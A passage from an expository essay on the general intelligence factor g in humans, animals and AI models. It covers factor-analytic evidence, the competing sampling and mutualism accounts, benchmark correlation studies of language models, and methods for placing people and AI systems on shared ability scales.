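g would be of little interest if it depended heavily on which tests a psychologist chose. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) checked this with 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart, or the twins' relatives and spouses. They took 42 tests from three batteries that different researchers had designed with different ideas about intelligence. One battery emphasised reasoning from examples and verbal knowledge, another emphasised patterns and shapes, and the third was the Wechsler scale. Johnson and colleagues extracted a general factor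 from each battery separately, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the result with five batteries.

Earlier studies had reported similar agreement when they extracted g from one set of tests by several methods. Johnson and colleagues point out that a 1938 theorem nearly guarantees such agreement. When many scores all correlate positively, any two weighted sums of them will correlate almost perfectly as long as every weight is positive. Their result is more informative because the three batteries had no tests in common. The theorem also implies that, with a broad enough set of tests, the choice of weights hardly affects how people rank. The weights mattered a great deal for systems A and B in the earlier table because there were only three tasks and each system was strong where the other was weak.

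Johnson and colleagues suggest that the general factor, g, accounted for perhaps half of the variation in test scores. They warn against treating the rest as noise, because other abilities also showed up consistently across test batteries. A test of working out family relationships had a loading of 0.85 on g, but a test that involved tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of only 0.31, so g accounted for less than a tenth of the variance in that test.

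Scores on g also predict outcomes outside the testing room. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, say that g predicts outcomes such as school achievement, occupation, job performance, social mobility, health and survival better than any specific ability alone. These are tendencies across large groups. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would leave 91 per cent of the variance in an outcome unexplained.

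### Narrow and broad abilities

Spearman's Latin and French exercises suggested that some abilities are narrower than g but broader than what a single test measures. The American psychologist John Carroll found such abilities throughout the literature when he reanalysed more than 460 datasets for a survey published in 1993. He arranged abilities in three levels, with narrow ones, such as memory span, at the bottom. Groups of narrow abilities that correlate especially strongly form the broad abilities in the middle. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so he placed g at the top.

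Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines this hierarchy with an earlier distinction between two broad abilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on acquired knowledge, and crystallized intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and experience. Burkart and colleagues describe the theory as a consensus model, but John Horn, one of the theorists it is named after, never accepted the general factor at the top of the hierarchy. He called it a hodgepodge of distinct abilities whose composition changes with the tests. Carroll himself wrote that the lower-level abilities in a data set flavour its general factor. The close agreement that Johnson and colleagues found suggests that this influence is small when test batteries are broad, but it could be large in a battery made up mostly of spatial puzzles, for example.

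Louis Thurstone had rejected Spearman's picture in the 1930s. He found that his tests fell into about seven clusters, including verbal comprehension, number and spatial ability, and he thought that a single score concealed the differences that mattered most. His argument also had a mathematical side, because the same correlations can support quite different sets of factors. Suppose that two verbal tests correlate at 0.6 with each other, two spatial tests do the same, and each verbal test correlates at 0.3 with each spatial one. Two descriptions fit these numbers equally well:

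| | Verbal tests | Spatial tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Spearman's style:** general factor | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| second factor, which contrasts the two kinds of test | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| **Thurstone's style:** verbal factor | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| spatial factor | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Statisticians move from one description to the other by rotating the factors, which leaves the predicted correlations unchanged. Whether they rotate can affect whether a study reports a general factor (g). Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 99 chimpanzees in which g seemed to be missing from the rotated factors but was present in the unrotated ones.

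Thurstone's clusters are real and useful, but they did not eliminate g. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* explains that the group factors still correlate with one another, so a general factor reappears at the level above them. The data are consistent with both a general factor and several broad abilities, and the broad abilities may be more useful for judging whether someone would make a good architect.

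Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences departs further from Spearman. In a commentary on the article by Burkart and colleagues, Gardner argues that IQ tests measure "scholastic intelligence", a mixture of linguistic and logical skills with some spatial ability. He proposes several relatively independent intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. His evidence comes from anthropology, neuropsychology and other fields, and includes prodigies and autistic people who are exceptionally strong in one area but not in others. He chose not to use pencil-and-paper tests, which he says almost always produce scores that correlate positively with each other.

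Two abilities can be correlated across a group even if some people are strong in one and weak in the other. Spearman noted that the best musician in his school was far from the top academically, yet musical and academic ability correlated across the group. Gardner concedes that without comparable tests of his other intelligences, nobody knows how strongly many of them correlate. For social abilities, another commentary in the same collection cites an analysis of 53 studies in which scores on tests of reasoning about emotions correlated at 0.30 with general intelligence. That is well above zero but far below most of the correlations in Spearman's table, so a high g score is a weak predictor of a person's skill with emotions.

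### A summary or a cause

The claim that g exists can refer to psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, or to psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the regularity (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Psychometric g is like a share index, which summarizes how a stock market is doing but doesn't push up any company's share price. Spearman thought of g as a cause, a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed processing speed or a particular brain network as the cause.

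Factor analysis cannot settle whether test scores reflect one general ability, partly because it studies differences between people. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes how supporters of a causal g go a step further, inferring from a factor that distinguishes people that there is an ability at work inside each of them. But if everyone had exactly the same memory, memory would contribute nothing to g, even if every test required it. A strong general factor could also appear when no single ability is used in all the tests.

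### Thomson's many elements

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed how this could happen. Suppose a mind contains 1,000 small elements, and how well each one works varies from person to person, independently of the others. Every test draws on 600 of these elements, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 600 work.

Any two such tests will share about 360 elements, because 60 per cent of the 600 in one test will also be in the other. The correlation between their scores is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test, which is 360/600, or 0.6. A factor analysis of many such tests would find a general factor that accounts for 60 per cent of the variance. Yet hardly any elements are common to all the tests. With ten tests, the chance that a particular element is in every one is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, so only about six of the thousand elements would be.

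Thomson's model can even reproduce Spearman's hierarchy. If one test draws on a proportion *p* of the elements and another on a proportion *q*, their correlation is √(*pq*), exactly as it would be if their loadings on a general factor were √*p* and √*q*. If classics draws on 92 per cent of the elements, music on 42 per cent, and the other subjects on suitable proportions, the model reproduces the school's correlations as well as a single ability does.

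It also explains the agreement Johnson and colleagues found. Randomly drawn tests overlap as much across batteries as within one, so a single factor fits all the batteries together and their general factors coincide. The agreement is therefore strong evidence that g is a stable summary, but it doesn't show whether one ability underlies g.

According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, most intelligence researchers ignore sampling theories like Thomson's, although they are not easy to dismiss. Under these theories, scores on different tests correlate positively (the "positive manifold") because each test measures more than one thing. The correlations would vanish if psychologists could build tests that each measured only one.

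### Mutualism and process overlap

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they called mutualism. In their model, a child's mental abilities start out unrelated and then help one another grow. For instance, a larger vocabulary helps a child follow an argument, and practice in reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean.

A simplified version with two abilities shows the effect. Suppose each ability's final level is its own potential plus one third of the other's final level. A child with a potential of 8 in vocabulary and 16 in reasoning reaches final levels of 15 and 21, because 8 + 21/3 = 15 and 16 + 15/3 = 21. Among many children whose two potentials are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 0.6, as in Thomson's example. But here the abilities themselves are connected by adulthood, so even tests that each measured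 only one ability would correlate.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's view. They also hold that each test draws on many processes, but they think some processes are used in more tests than others. Most tests use executive processes, which direct attention and keep track of information during a task, while fewer use verbal or spatial processes. A weak executive process can also act as a bottleneck. If someone's attention fails on half of the problems in a test, excellent verbal skills can't raise the score above 50 per cent. Scores correlate because the same few bottlenecks affect so many tests, and g summarises those correlations.

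There are other possibilities. McFarland's simulation study, *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, states its conclusion in its title.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

A single ability, Thomson's elements and mutualism can all produce the same table of correlations, so researchers need other kinds of evidence. The most direct would come from pure tests, which each measure strictly one thing. Thomson's theory would gain support if the correlations disappeared as tests became purer, and lose it if they persisted. But *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says that such tests appear impossible to develop.

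Mutualism predicts that abilities should be more loosely connected in young children. One of the animal studies that Burkart and colleagues review also tested 105 two-year-old children and found three separate factors, with no g. That result would fit mutualism, but Burkart and colleagues judge the study inconclusive, partly because the children scored much the same on some of the tasks. Spearman found that pitch discrimination and intelligence were about as closely related in older children as in younger ones, but his pupils were nine to fourteen, and abilities might do most of their strengthening of one another before that age.

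Burkart and colleagues report that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, correlates with g at 0.72 on average and is statistically indistinguishable from it in some studies. This favours accounts in which a few processes matter a great deal, and it fits both process overlap and a single general ability. It is hard to reconcile with a version of Thomson's model in which a thousand elements all matter equally.

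Training experiments can test for causes by changing one process and measuring the effects on others. In people, Burkart and colleagues find that some kinds of working memory training raise general intelligence and others do not, and that it isn't always clear whether the training improves memory itself or just teaches better strategies. In an experiment with 29 mice, training raised general performance, largely by improving selective attention. Attention therefore seems to be one cause of differences in g among mice, but there may be other causes, and the result may not apply to people.

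No study has settled whether g is one capacity or a sum of many elements, but the answer affects what people can infer from g about more capable minds. Improving a single capacity should improve performance on everything at once, whereas a mind would need a great many separate improvements to reach much higher general ability if g is a sum. In either case, g can summarise how people differ now.

### General factors in other animals

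If a general factor requires language or schooling, animals should not have one. Burkart and colleagues reviewed the studies that had looked, most of which used learning tasks such as finding a route through a maze, telling smells apart or choosing between shapes. These are some of the results:

| Animals tested | Cognitive tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 mice | 5 | General factor, 38% of variance |
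| 60 mice | 6 | None; largest factor accounted for 19% |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 | Two separate factors |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 | General factor, about half of the differences heritable |
| 68 border collies | 6 | General factor, 17% of variance |
| 11 bowerbirds | 6 | General factor, 44% of variance |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | General factor, 34% of variance |

The evidence for a general ability in animals is strongest for mice. Many experiments have found a general factor that accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in their test scores, not far below the human figure. The factor also predicts performance on tasks that seem to require reasoning, such as working out what an unfamiliar object signifies by ruling out familiar ones. One experiment measured 43 mice in 21 other ways, including running speed, balance and fear, and found that general activity, physical ability and fear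 did not explain the factor. The results of the chimpanzee studies conflict, although the results were stable when researchers retested 86 of the 99 chimpanzees two years later.

Many of the other studies are too small to support firm conclusions. With 16 birds, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.25 or more between unrelated tasks, and factor analysis will always find a largest factor. Small samples can also hide a real general factor. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, warn that factor methods can give spurious results when researchers misapply them, and recommend models that analyse the traits without first reducing them to a few factors. Animals' scores also vary too much from one occasion to the next to correlate strongly with anything. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, which combined 44 studies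 of 25 species, found average repeatabilities of only 0.15 to 0.28, where 1 would mean that an animal's performance never varied.

Even a reliable factor may reflect one specific skill that all the tasks require. Pheasants' scores on tasks that involved learning which colours led to food yielded a single factor. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* attributes this factor to associative learning, since every task required the birds to connect a cue with a reward. Similarly, test batteries that consist mostly of mazes may measure only a sense of direction.

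More recent studies have added species, but these doubts remain. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report such a structure in pigeons, whose brains researchers can study experimentally. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but calls it "presently only a statistical construct" that still needs validation. The factor may not predict success as human g does. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* found that wild birds with higher general performance tended to have fewer young leave the nest.

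These studies make it likely that scores correlate positively in some other mammals and probably in some birds. They are much weaker evidence that the same ability causes the correlation in every species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes that animals may do well on a battery mainly through associative learning, whereas people are more likely to look for rules. Two replies to Burkart and colleagues dispute the inference from correlated scores to a general ability. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait that could evolve. The title of the other reply, Arden and Zietsch's *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (2017), makes a similar point.

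### Why a factor within a species does not rank species

Even if mice and people both have a general factor, the factor analysis doesn't show that they sit at different points on the same scale. A mouse's g score measures how far it is above or below other mice on tests for mice, just as an IQ score compares a person with other people. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* describes g as a feature of the population sample, not a measure of how general any individual's abilities are.

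The two questions can have very different answers. In an invented example, three animals from each of two species take a spatial test and a social test.

| | Spatial score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Species X | 50, 60, 70 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Species Y | 10, 20, 30 | 50, 60, 70 |

The scores are in the same order in each column, so the animal that scores 50 on the spatial test in species X scores 10 on the social one. Within each species, the two tests correlate perfectly and one general factor accounts for all the differences. But across all six animals, the correlation is −0.71. Species X does better on the spatial test and species Y on the social one, so which species ranks higher overall depends entirely on how the tests are weighted. Real species can differ in a similar way. When researchers gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees and children of about two and a half, the two groups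 did equally well on physical problems, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities, but the children did better on social ones.

A factor analysis of one species also cannot detect abilities that every member has. Almost all people can learn a language, so this ability explains little of the variation in their test scores, yet it is one of the largest differences between people and mice.

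Burkart and colleagues use a capital G for a general factor in direct comparisons between species, and the evidence for one among primates is fairly good. An analysis of 24 groups of primates, mostly genera, on nine kinds of laboratory problem found a G that correctly predicted 85 per cent of their rankings, with the great apes on top. Another, of 62 species, used reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food, and found a G that accounted for 65 per cent of the variance. Both versions of G correlated with brain size. Studies that tested individual animals from several species gave weaker support, and one of 99 animals from seven primate species found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that species of similar general ability may differ mainly in specialised skills.

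This is evidence that some groups of minds can be put in a rough order. But primates are close relatives with similar brains and ways of life, and people chose the tasks. The Max Planck Institute's *More Than One Cognition* reports an argument that researchers who compare species overvalue human-like abilities and wrongly assume that skills cluster in other animals as they do in people. A bird that remembers where it stored its food might do very well on tests of spatial memory and poorly on tests of tool use. The more two minds differ, the more their order depends on who designs the tests. Researchers have also extracted general factors from AI systems' scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports one that accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. Such a factor likewise describes how the systems in the sample differ from one another,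 not where they stand relative to people.

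## Do AI systems differ from one another along one dimension?

Researchers have analysed AI models' scores much as Spearman analysed his pupils' marks, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, not the gaps between their scores.) The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

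### How many factors?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, was the first to study the question with data. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the basic skill of predicting text). Model size was more closely related to comprehension than to the other two. Instruction tuning, extra training in following users' requests, was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling. These patterns were tentative because the study covered only 29 models.

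A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models. Their paper, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reports an average correlation of 0.73 between the 12 tests. Scores on the factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Ilić and Gignac described the factor as achievement rather than intelligence. They thought it resembled crystallized intelligence, the use of acquired knowledge, and saw little evidence of the fluid kind. The same caution applies to every study of this type, because benchmarks measure what a model can do after training. A general factor in the scores is therefore a factor in skill, which Chollet distinguishes from intelligence.

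Most studies from 2026 also report one factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that correlated at more than 0.76 with each of ten widely used benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard with four benchmarks of economically useful work, such as professional tasks and customer service, and eight mostly academic benchmarks. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one factor across six areas of creativity.

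In contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reported eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. The study's tasks were more varied than most, and its rule for keeping factors was more generous, since it kept any factor that accounted for more variance than an average single test. Haznitrama and Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those that usually turn up by chance in random data of the same size.

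The results can also depend on how a researcher processes the scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found one dominant factor in the raw scores of several thousand models on a set of puzzles and language tasks. When he transformed the scores to allow for lucky guesses and the 100 per cent ceiling, he found three sizeable factors instead, which accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. A similar transformation of Zhu's data had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent.

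| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor, 66% of variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors; largest has 72% of shared variance in raw scores |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor; first component has 79% of variance |
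| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | One factor, 82% of variance, creativity only |

Studies find such different numbers of factors that the number can't be a fixed fact about AI models. Kearns kept five factors under parallel analysis, partly because with thousands of models even a weak factor stands out from chance. The size of the largest factor is more consistent. It accounts for about two thirds or more of the variance analysed in the studies that report it, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for g in people.

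### A weaker second dimension

The largest factor leaves some differences between models unexplained. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a pattern in these differences using principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captured about half the variance. That is less than in the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied, including video, games and computer-aided design.

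The second component was only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or doing simulated office work but poor at vision and advanced maths. A colleague who saw the analyst's weights recognised the pattern as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

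Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, reached a similar result. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23 per cent of the possible model-benchmark pairs, then hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Predictions were most accurate when the method used two dimensions to describe the differences between models, and got worse with a third. Given half of a model's scores, their best method typically predicted the other half to within 4.6 points out of 100.

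The first dimension was again general capability, and every benchmark contributed to it in the same direction. The second had coding and the handling of long documents at one end, and competition maths and web research at the other. Four of the five models nearest the coding end were older Claude models. Epoch's second component also separated Claude from advanced maths, but it had tests of computer use at Claude's end, whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos found tests of web research at the opposite end. The second dimension probably reflects what each company chose to work on, and its exact meaning depends on which benchmarks are included.

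Even a weak dimension can help predict scores. Zhu tried to predict each economic benchmark from the other eleven. Their average explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors together explained 81 per cent. The three factors also improved predictions for most of the academic benchmarks. These gains disappeared with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

### Has the general factor weakened?

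Krakauer argues that the general factor among AI models rose and then fell. He compiled scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. He could find 42 per cent of the possible scores, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on new ones. His main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90 per cent of the variance in these scores and the second captured 7 per cent.

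He then dropped the science benchmark, which many early models lacked, and analysed four periods separately.

| Period | Main development | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Growth in model size | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large general-purpose models | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | More competition and more varied designs | 7 | 80% |
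| September 2024 onwards | Reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, companies at first followed the same approach of larger models and more data, so models improved at everything together. They then began to specialise. In the last period, a second component seemed to separate reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, from models that rely on broad knowledge.

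The fall to 64 per cent is weak evidence for this, because the last period has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to test. He shuffled the scores within each benchmark, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty still produced a first component that explained at least 64 per cent of the variance, and with four models chance would produce a component that large more often. The 64 per cent figure is therefore compatible with a strong general factor or with no general factor. None of the analyses he could test confirmed a second factor.

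The earlier fall is more reliable. On all five benchmarks, the first component's share dropped from 92 to 77 per cent between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Reasoning models can't be the cause, because they arrived later. But with samples this small, one or two unusual models could still make a large difference. When Krakauer added models in order of release without removing the old ones, the first component's share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90 per cent.

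Krakauer also finds signs of trade-offs underneath the general factor. After he removed the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of that average is a result of the calculation itself. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it was almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

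After Krakauer removed the first component, competition maths still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. The two pairs may draw on somewhat different skills. But the correlation between maths and science was much weaker in the third period than in the second, so the grouping may not be stable.

### Other causes of a strong first component

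A single underlying ability could produce a first component that explains 75 or 90 per cent of the variance in scores, but so could several other causes.

The simplest explanation for correlations between benchmarks is that AI models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Spearman adjusted his pupils' results for age to avoid this problem. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from many years will show higher correlations, even if current models differ from each other.

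Three studies tried to correct for this. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance across the five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu made a similar correction, and the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the margin of error includes no change. Kearns corrected for the number of parameters instead of the date, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A general factor remains after each correction, though it is probably weaker.

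These corrections may also remove too much. If models had one underlying ability that engineers improved every year, adjusting for release date would remove much of that ability along with everything else that changed. Zhu makes this point about his own adjustment. The adjusted and unadjusted figures measure different things, and neither is the true strength of a single ability.

The number of dimensions found also depends on the range of models in the sample. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) calculated an effective number of dimensions, which is 1 if one component carries all the variance and equals the number of benchmarks if the variance is spread evenly. It was 2.1 for 295 models on 12 benchmarks, but 4.8 for the better half of those models. Wang then randomly split the 12 benchmarks in half 500 times, and in 92 per cent of the splits, different models came first on the two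 halves.

Scores on two benchmarks correlate less strongly when the models differ less in ability, even if both benchmarks measure the same ability. A weaker correlation among the best models therefore doesn't establish that they have more separate abilities than weak ones. Suppose that each score is a model's ability plus independent random noise with a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 9 across the sample, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9. In a group of closely matched models where ability has a variance of only 1, the correlation falls to 0.5 because noise makes up more of the differences between scores. This could also explain part of the decline that Krakauer found, especially as leading models approached perfect scores on the older benchmarks and had little room left to differ.

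Shared training data is another possible cause. Krakauer points out that companies train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. A company that collects more of this text, or filters it better, will improve its model's knowledge of chemistry, law and history at the same time, even if the model learns each subject separately.

Companies also work on many skills at once. Suppose one company spends $10 million on each of three skills (coding, maths and legal writing), a second spends $20 million on each, and a third spends $30 million on each. Every skill improves in proportion to the money spent on it, and progress in one does nothing for the others. The three companies' models will rank in order of spending on all three benchmarks. The scores will correlate perfectly and the first component will capture all the variance, but only because each company spent the same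 amount on every skill.

Thomson raised the same difficulty about human intelligence, where many separate elements can produce the same correlations as one ability. The difficulty is more serious for AI because companies use their budgets and training data to choose which skills their models will acquire.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and developers do unrelated work to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

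Some AI systems are good at only one task, while others are good at many. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, but they overtook specialised programs at translation, summarising and many other language tasks.

Epoch treats its second component as mild evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks that involve using software tools, and its models became very good at both but not exceptional at advanced maths. If a single ability determined performance on every task, that effort should have improved maths just as much. Epoch sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if general improvement were enough. This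 spending isn't conclusive evidence, because training on one industry's tasks might also help with others.

To tell the two worlds apart, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that no developer has trained for. If the models' scores on it closely followed the first component, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure that a test is unusual. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which would bias the evidence towards the contingent world.

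Some studies have come close to such a test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models Raven's matrices, a classic test of fluid intelligence in which the test-taker works out the missing figure in a grid of patterns. Scores on a version that used images had almost no correlation, 0.09, with the models' average on standard benchmarks. This is only weak evidence for the contingent world, because the sample had at most ten models and many struggled with images in general. The overall score, which combined the matrices with tests of spatial memory and of adapting to changed rules, had a correlation of 0.86 with the benchmark average.

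*AGC-Bench* reports that, after a statistical adjustment for fluid reasoning, one factor captured 77 per cent of the remaining variance in creativity scores. The scores therefore have something in common that the reasoning measure did not capture. This could be a separate creative ability, or the part of a single general ability that an imperfect measure of reasoning missed.

A training experiment would test this more directly than any of these comparisons, as it did with the mice whose attention researchers trained. Engineers could train copies of one model on different skills and measure how much each copy improved at the skills it had not practised. Large gains across those skills would support the deep world. Differences in release date and budget would not confound the results, because every copy would start from the same model.

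The actual world is probably somewhere between the two. Epoch expects broad progress to continue even in a contingent world, as long as companies can afford to train models on everything. But they would have to pay for each improvement separately, and a model could stay weak at anything nobody had thought to include in its training.

### Abilities that factor analysis misses

The ADeLe Team, which developed a method of describing AI models by 18 separate capabilities, objects to any use of factor analysis on AI models. The team accepts that factor analysis has worked well in psychology, but argues that it needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that AI meets neither condition.

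The population matters because factor analysis overlooks abilities that don't vary, such as language in people. Suppose three models take four tests.

| | Spelling | Essay writing | Maths | Reading a clock face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 0 |

One factor explains every difference between these three models. The analysis doesn't show that they can all spell perfectly or that none of them can read a clock, because they don't differ in those abilities. If a fourth model learned to read clocks but did worse at essays, a second factor might appear. The structure of human abilities stays much the same from one generation to the next, but AI companies replace their models every few months and can change what the models have in common.

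Diverse tests matter because an ability that no test measures can't show up as a factor. Psychologists spent decades assembling a broad range of tests for people. According to the ADeLe Team, AI researchers have mostly used whichever benchmarks were available, and Epoch's set leaned towards reasoning and maths. The team blames these two problems for the conflicting results. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić and Gignac found one, and Epoch found two components.

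The team adds that it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three capabilities and also that their abilities are jagged, meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others. This is right if each factor represents a capability inside the model, but not if factors only describe differences between models. The three models in the table are as jagged as possible, yet they differ along a single dimension because they are all jagged in the same way.

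The objection therefore defeats the claim that AI models have one ability, or three, or eight, but it is much weaker against the claim that existing language models can be roughly ranked. Different researchers have found a large first factor in samples from 2023 to 2026, even though the models changed quickly. The ranking also holds up in prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only five of its own results and data from models released before it, with a typical error of 4.8 points.

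Almost all benchmarks correlate positively, so the choice of benchmark weights matters little when models are far apart. Any sensible average will put a leading model of 2026 above one from 2020. Wang's random halves show that the weights matter much more near the top, where models are closely matched and a different set of benchmarks often puts a different model first.

This ranking applies only to systems that resemble those in the samples. AlphaGo could not have answered any questions on most of these benchmarks, so it would rank below the weakest chatbot on a general factor based on them, even when it was the best Go player in the world.

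## Can humans and AI systems be placed on the same scale?

People don't resemble the AI systems in those samples either, and they find different things hard. In a test called VPCT, test-takers look at a drawing of a ball and some ramps and predict which bucket the ball will fall into. Three volunteers made almost no mistakes, but many AI models have done badly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the best AI model scored 95 per cent, while highly educated people from other fields scored 22 per cent, slightly less than they could expect from guessing. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, gathered about fifty human scores like these in 2026 to compare people with AI.

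Suppose that a person reliably solves a ball puzzle but fails a chemistry question, and that an AI model does the reverse. A single scale can't represent this pattern. Item response theory, a statistical method for placing test-takers and questions on one scale, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Test-takers should usually succeed when their ability is above the difficulty and usually fail when it is below. The chemistry question would therefore have to be harder than the puzzle to fit the person's results, but easier to fit the model's.

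- The person's ability is above the puzzle's difficulty and below the chemistry question's, so the puzzle must be easier.
- The AI model's ability is above the chemistry question's difficulty and below the puzzle's, so the chemistry question must be easier.

No pair of difficulty values can satisfy both conditions. One solution is to drop the tests that cause the conflict. The lab did this when it put people and AI models on a single index, leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. The resulting ranking is tidy, but it excludes many of the tasks on which people have the biggest advantage.

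### Four scales instead of one

The lab's main analysis, from late August 2026, keeps all the benchmarks and gives every test-taker four abilities. It predicts a test-taker's score on a benchmark with this formula:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × S(a<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub>θ<sub>3</sub> + a<sub>4</sub>θ<sub>4</sub> − d)

- θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>4</sub> are the test-taker's four abilities.
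- a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>4</sub> are positive weights for how much the benchmark depends on each ability.
- d is the benchmark's difficulty.
- S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5.
- c is the score that a test-taker could get by guessing.

Suppose that a ball puzzle depends only on the first ability and a chemistry test only on the second, that each has a weight of 1 and a difficulty of 1.5, and that guessing never works. A person whose first two abilities are 3 and 0 should score 82 per cent on the puzzle and 18 per cent on chemistry. An AI model with abilities of 0 and 3 should get the reverse scores, so using two abilities accounts for both sets of results without contradiction.

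The analysis includes nine extra test-takers, each representing a group of people. The groups include average people, skilled generalists (such as science graduates working outside their own field), domain experts, top performers, and committees. The lab named the four abilities, or axes, after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

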